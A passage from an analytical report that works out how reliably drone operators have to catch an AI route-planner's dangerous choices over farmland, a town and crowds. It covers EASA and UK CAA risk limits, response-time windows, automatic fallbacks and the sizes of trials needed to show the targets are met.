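The limit on deaths is close to the one in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do. EASA counts deaths rather than fatal accidents, which matters over a crowd, where one crash could kill several people. Its limit also covers crashes from every cause. If engine failures and lost radio links accounted for half of the allowed deaths, operators over the town would need 99% instead of 98%. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108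 Rule* that the US rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

Many flights cross both farmland and town. EASA bases the ground risk class on the most densely populated segment of the route, which avoids averaging the risk over the whole flight. With 90% override effectiveness, the aircraft would cause five fatal accidents per million hours over the town. If it spent a tenth of its time there, the average would be about 0.5 and would appear to meet the limit, but the town's residents would face five times the tolerable risk while it was overhead.

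### Understanding, deciding and acting in time

To correct a dangerous choice, the operator has to understand that the route is dangerous, choose the right response and complete it in time. The company can set a target success rate for each step, as long as the three rates multiply to the required overall rate. The rates for the second and third steps count only cases in which the previous step succeeded.

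| | Understands | Decides correctly | Acts in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 97% | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| Town | 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98% |

The company can't assume that operators will be more careful over the town because more is at stake. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from a system that was right 80% of the time. When they could choose whether to see the system's reasoning, they asked for it on 41% of missions, and no more often on missions marked high-risk, where a mistake cost them more of a cash bonus. Seeing the reasoning made decisions faster but not more accurate, although the team's pooled results from this and earlier experiments did show better accuracy. Losing part of a bonus is far less serious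 than risking a death, so real operators might behave differently, but the company would have to test that.

The target for acting in time determines how much warning the operator needs. Suppose the time required, including radio delay and the aircraft's turn, is lognormal with a median of 5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. If the time available is 12 seconds, the share of late interventions is:

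P(T > 12) = 1 − Φ(ln(12/5) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.75) ≈ 4%

That just meets the farmland target. It fails the town's, because even operators who always understood and decided correctly would succeed only 96% of the time. To limit late interventions to 0.5%, the time available has to be:

5 × e^(0.5 × 2.576) ≈ 18 seconds

The town mission therefore needs about 6 more seconds. At 25 metres per second, a sensor would have to detect the crane from about 150 metres farther away. Having the AI display each new route 6 seconds before the aircraft commits to it may be cheaper than a longer-range sensor. Even if the aircraft had to circle during those seconds, ten route choices per flight hour would add only a minute.

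An automatic fallback could also make up the difference, for example by putting the aircraft into a holding pattern when it detects an obstacle and the operator hasn't responded. With 12 seconds available, the operator would be late in 4% of cases, and the fallback would have to save seven in eight of those to reach 0.5%. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) describes an onboard system that avoids other aircraft when remote control is delayed, while trying to follow the pilot's preference. In simulations, 84% of its commands matched the pilot's exact type of manoeuvre. That should make it easier for the pilot to take back control, but a system for avoiding other aircraft won't necessarily detect a crane.

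The assumed response times are plausible but not established. In *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) modelled the delay between advice to avoid another aircraft and the aircraft's response as lognormal, with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2.5. About 1.4% of these delays exceed 12 seconds, so the town would still need about 15 seconds. For a slow pilot who may also be talking to an air traffic controller, the team assumed 12 seconds, which would use up the whole farmland window. These delays are also modelling assumptions, and they start when the pilot receives advice, whereas the cargo operator has to notice the danger unaided.

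The pass mark should apply to the whole intervention rather than each step, because showing a 99.5% success rate for a single step takes 598 successes in a row, while showing 98% for the whole intervention takes 149.

### Why the operator can't be the main safeguard over a crowd

A trial with 1,497 operators is unrealistic, and few people could reach 99.8% anyway. The company therefore needs another safeguard to provide most of the risk reduction over the crowd. If operators correct 90% of dangerous choices and an automatic fallback stops 98% of those they miss, only 0.2% get through. Showing this with 97.5% confidence for each part takes 36 operators and 183 fallback tests, all without a failure. As with the infusion pump's limiter, the fallback tests have to use the failures that operators miss, so a fallback that relied on the map that omits the crane would not pass.

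The same approach would help over the town, where a fallback would have to stop only 80% of what operators missed. Testing would then take 36 operators instead of 149, plus 17 fallback tests, and the operators could keep the 12-second window. A company with 20 remote pilots will still find it hard to recruit 36.

A parachute would reduce the chance that a crash kills someone. EASA rates ground risk in classes about a factor of ten apart, and gives one or two classes of credit for measures that soften the impact, depending on the evidence. One class of credit would reduce the share of fatal crashes over the crowd from 50% to 5%, and the operator would again need 98%. Over the town, it would reduce the share to 0.5%. The limit on deaths would then require only 80%, so the limit on lost aircraft would become the stricter one, requiring 90%. This assumes that the parachute still works after the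 aircraft hits a crane at low height.

EASA is similarly cautious about crowds. Its method covers ground risk classes only up to 7, and an aircraft between 1 and 3 metres across gets class 8 over a crowd, before any credit for safety measures. Larger aircraft are outside the method altogether when they fly over crowds. The company could also fly around the crowd, which is probably the best solution unless the cargo is urgent.

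### A limit on needless overrides

To set this limit, the company can compare the cost of aborted flights with the value of the aircraft that supervision saves.

Suppose an aircraft and its cargo are worth $100,000 and an aborted flight costs $500. Over farmland, operators who correct 90% of dangerous choices save 0.9 aircraft per 1,000 hours, worth $90,000. Needlessly aborting 180 flights in that time would cancel out the savings. If the company is willing to spend $50,000 on needless aborts, it can allow 100 of them, or 1% of the system's roughly 10,000 correct choices. Showing that operators meet this limit takes 299 independent correct choices with no needless override.

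At that limit, operators would still make more than 100 needless overrides for every useful one, which could make them hesitate when a route really is dangerous. Meeting the 90% and 1% limits together requires a d′ of about 3.6, and meeting the 98% and 1% limits requires about 4.4. The nurses in the earlier example had a d′ of 2.93.

Telling operators how confident the AI is may not solve this. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students did a similar vehicle-selection task. When the system reported being only "somewhat" confident, the students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice. Overall, the confidence information didn't make them more accurate.

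A cheaper override would help more. If the operator could make the aircraft circle for a minute at a cost of $5, the $50,000 would pay for 10,000 of these holds, enough for every route choice. The operator would then have time to check a suspicious route without abandoning the flight.

On flights over the town, needless overrides can also kill people. If one aborted flight in 10,000 ended in a crash, 100 aborted flights per 1,000 hours would cause 0.5 fatal accidents per million hours. That is half the limit, so operators would have to correct 99% of dangerous choices to stay within the other half. The company therefore has to show that aborting is safe before it relies on the 98% figure.

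### The criteria for each mission

| | Farmland | Town | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override effectiveness | At least 90% | At least 98% | At least 90%, plus a fallback that stops at least 98% of the misses |
| Time to return to a safe route | 12 seconds | 18 seconds | 12 seconds for the operator |
| Needless overrides | At most 1% of correct choices | At most 1%, with evidence that aborting is safe | At most 1%, including the fallback's, with evidence that aborting is safe |
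| Trial, with no misses allowed | 29 operators | 149 operators | 36 operators and 183 fallback tests |
| Conditions | Rostered operators, normal radio delay, one unannounced failure each | The same, with town obstacles and air traffic calls | The same as for the town, with fallback tests based on operators' misses |
| If the system fails | People plan the routes | Flights stay over farmland | No flights over crowds |

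Operators who only just met the farmland targets would have a true success rate of about 90.3%, so they would have only a 5% chance of passing this trial, which requires 29 successes in a row. The company should design for a higher success rate. If it raised the success rate of each of the three steps to 99%, which would require a 16-second window, override effectiveness would be about 97%. It could then use the plan that tests 103 failures and allows up to five misses, which such a system would pass 91% of the time.

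The company also needs evidence that the AI makes only one dangerous choice per 1,000 hours. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses the zero-failure rule for the reliability of whole drone operations. Its *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* requires 30, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 test hours without a failure, depending on the risk class. An operator approved to fly over up to 500 people per square kilometre may be able to fly over up to 5,000 after 3,000 hours without losing control, if the denser area brings no new hazards, such as more cranes.

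The company would learn little about its operators' performance from those 3,000 hours. The AI would make about three dangerous choices, and if operators corrected all three, the company could be 95% confident only that override effectiveness was at least 37%. With flight experience alone, the company would need about 150,000 hours without a crash to show that it met the town's limit of one crash per 50,000 hours. A trial with staged failures is much faster, but it depends on a good estimate of the AI's failure rate.

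### Which assumptions decide the result

The next table varies the AI's failure rate. The numbers in brackets are the consecutive successes needed at 95% confidence if the operator is the only safeguard.

| Dangerous choices per 1,000 hours | Farmland | Town | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% (299) | 99.8% (1,497) | 99.98% (about 15,000) |
| 1 | 90% (29) | 98% (149) | 99.8% (1,497) |
| 0.1 | None | 80% (14) | 98% (149) |

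If the AI fails a tenth as often, the crowd mission becomes as demanding as the town mission was before, provided that operators catch the remaining failures equally well. The estimate of the failure rate therefore has to be good. If it came from three dangerous choices in 3,000 hours, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6 per 1,000 hours. Operators would then need to catch about 96% of dangerous choices over farmland and 99.2% over the town.

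The chance that a crash kills matters just as much, because it multiplies the failure rate. If the aircraft endangered 65 m² instead of 10 m², the town mission would require 99.7% and almost 1,000 operators. If roofs protected nine in ten people in the town, the limit on lost aircraft would again be the stricter limit, and 90% would be enough. The company may gain more from measuring these two quantities than from arguing over whether its operators achieve 97% or 98%.

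The spread of response times decides whether the window is long enough. The median stays at 5 seconds in every row below.

| Log standard deviation | Late with 12 s available | Window for farmland (4% late) | Window for town (0.5% late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 8 s | 11 s |
| 0.5 | 4% | 12 s | 18 s |
| 0.7 | 11% | 17 s | 30 s |

With the smallest spread, a 12-second window is long enough even for the town. With the largest spread, override effectiveness for farmland would fall to about 84%, so the window would be too short even there.

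A small trial can't measure the spread precisely. If 29 operators had a log standard deviation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.68, which would make between 1.4% and 10% of interventions late. To be safe if the true value were 0.68, the company would have to allow about 16 seconds over farmland and 29 seconds over the town.
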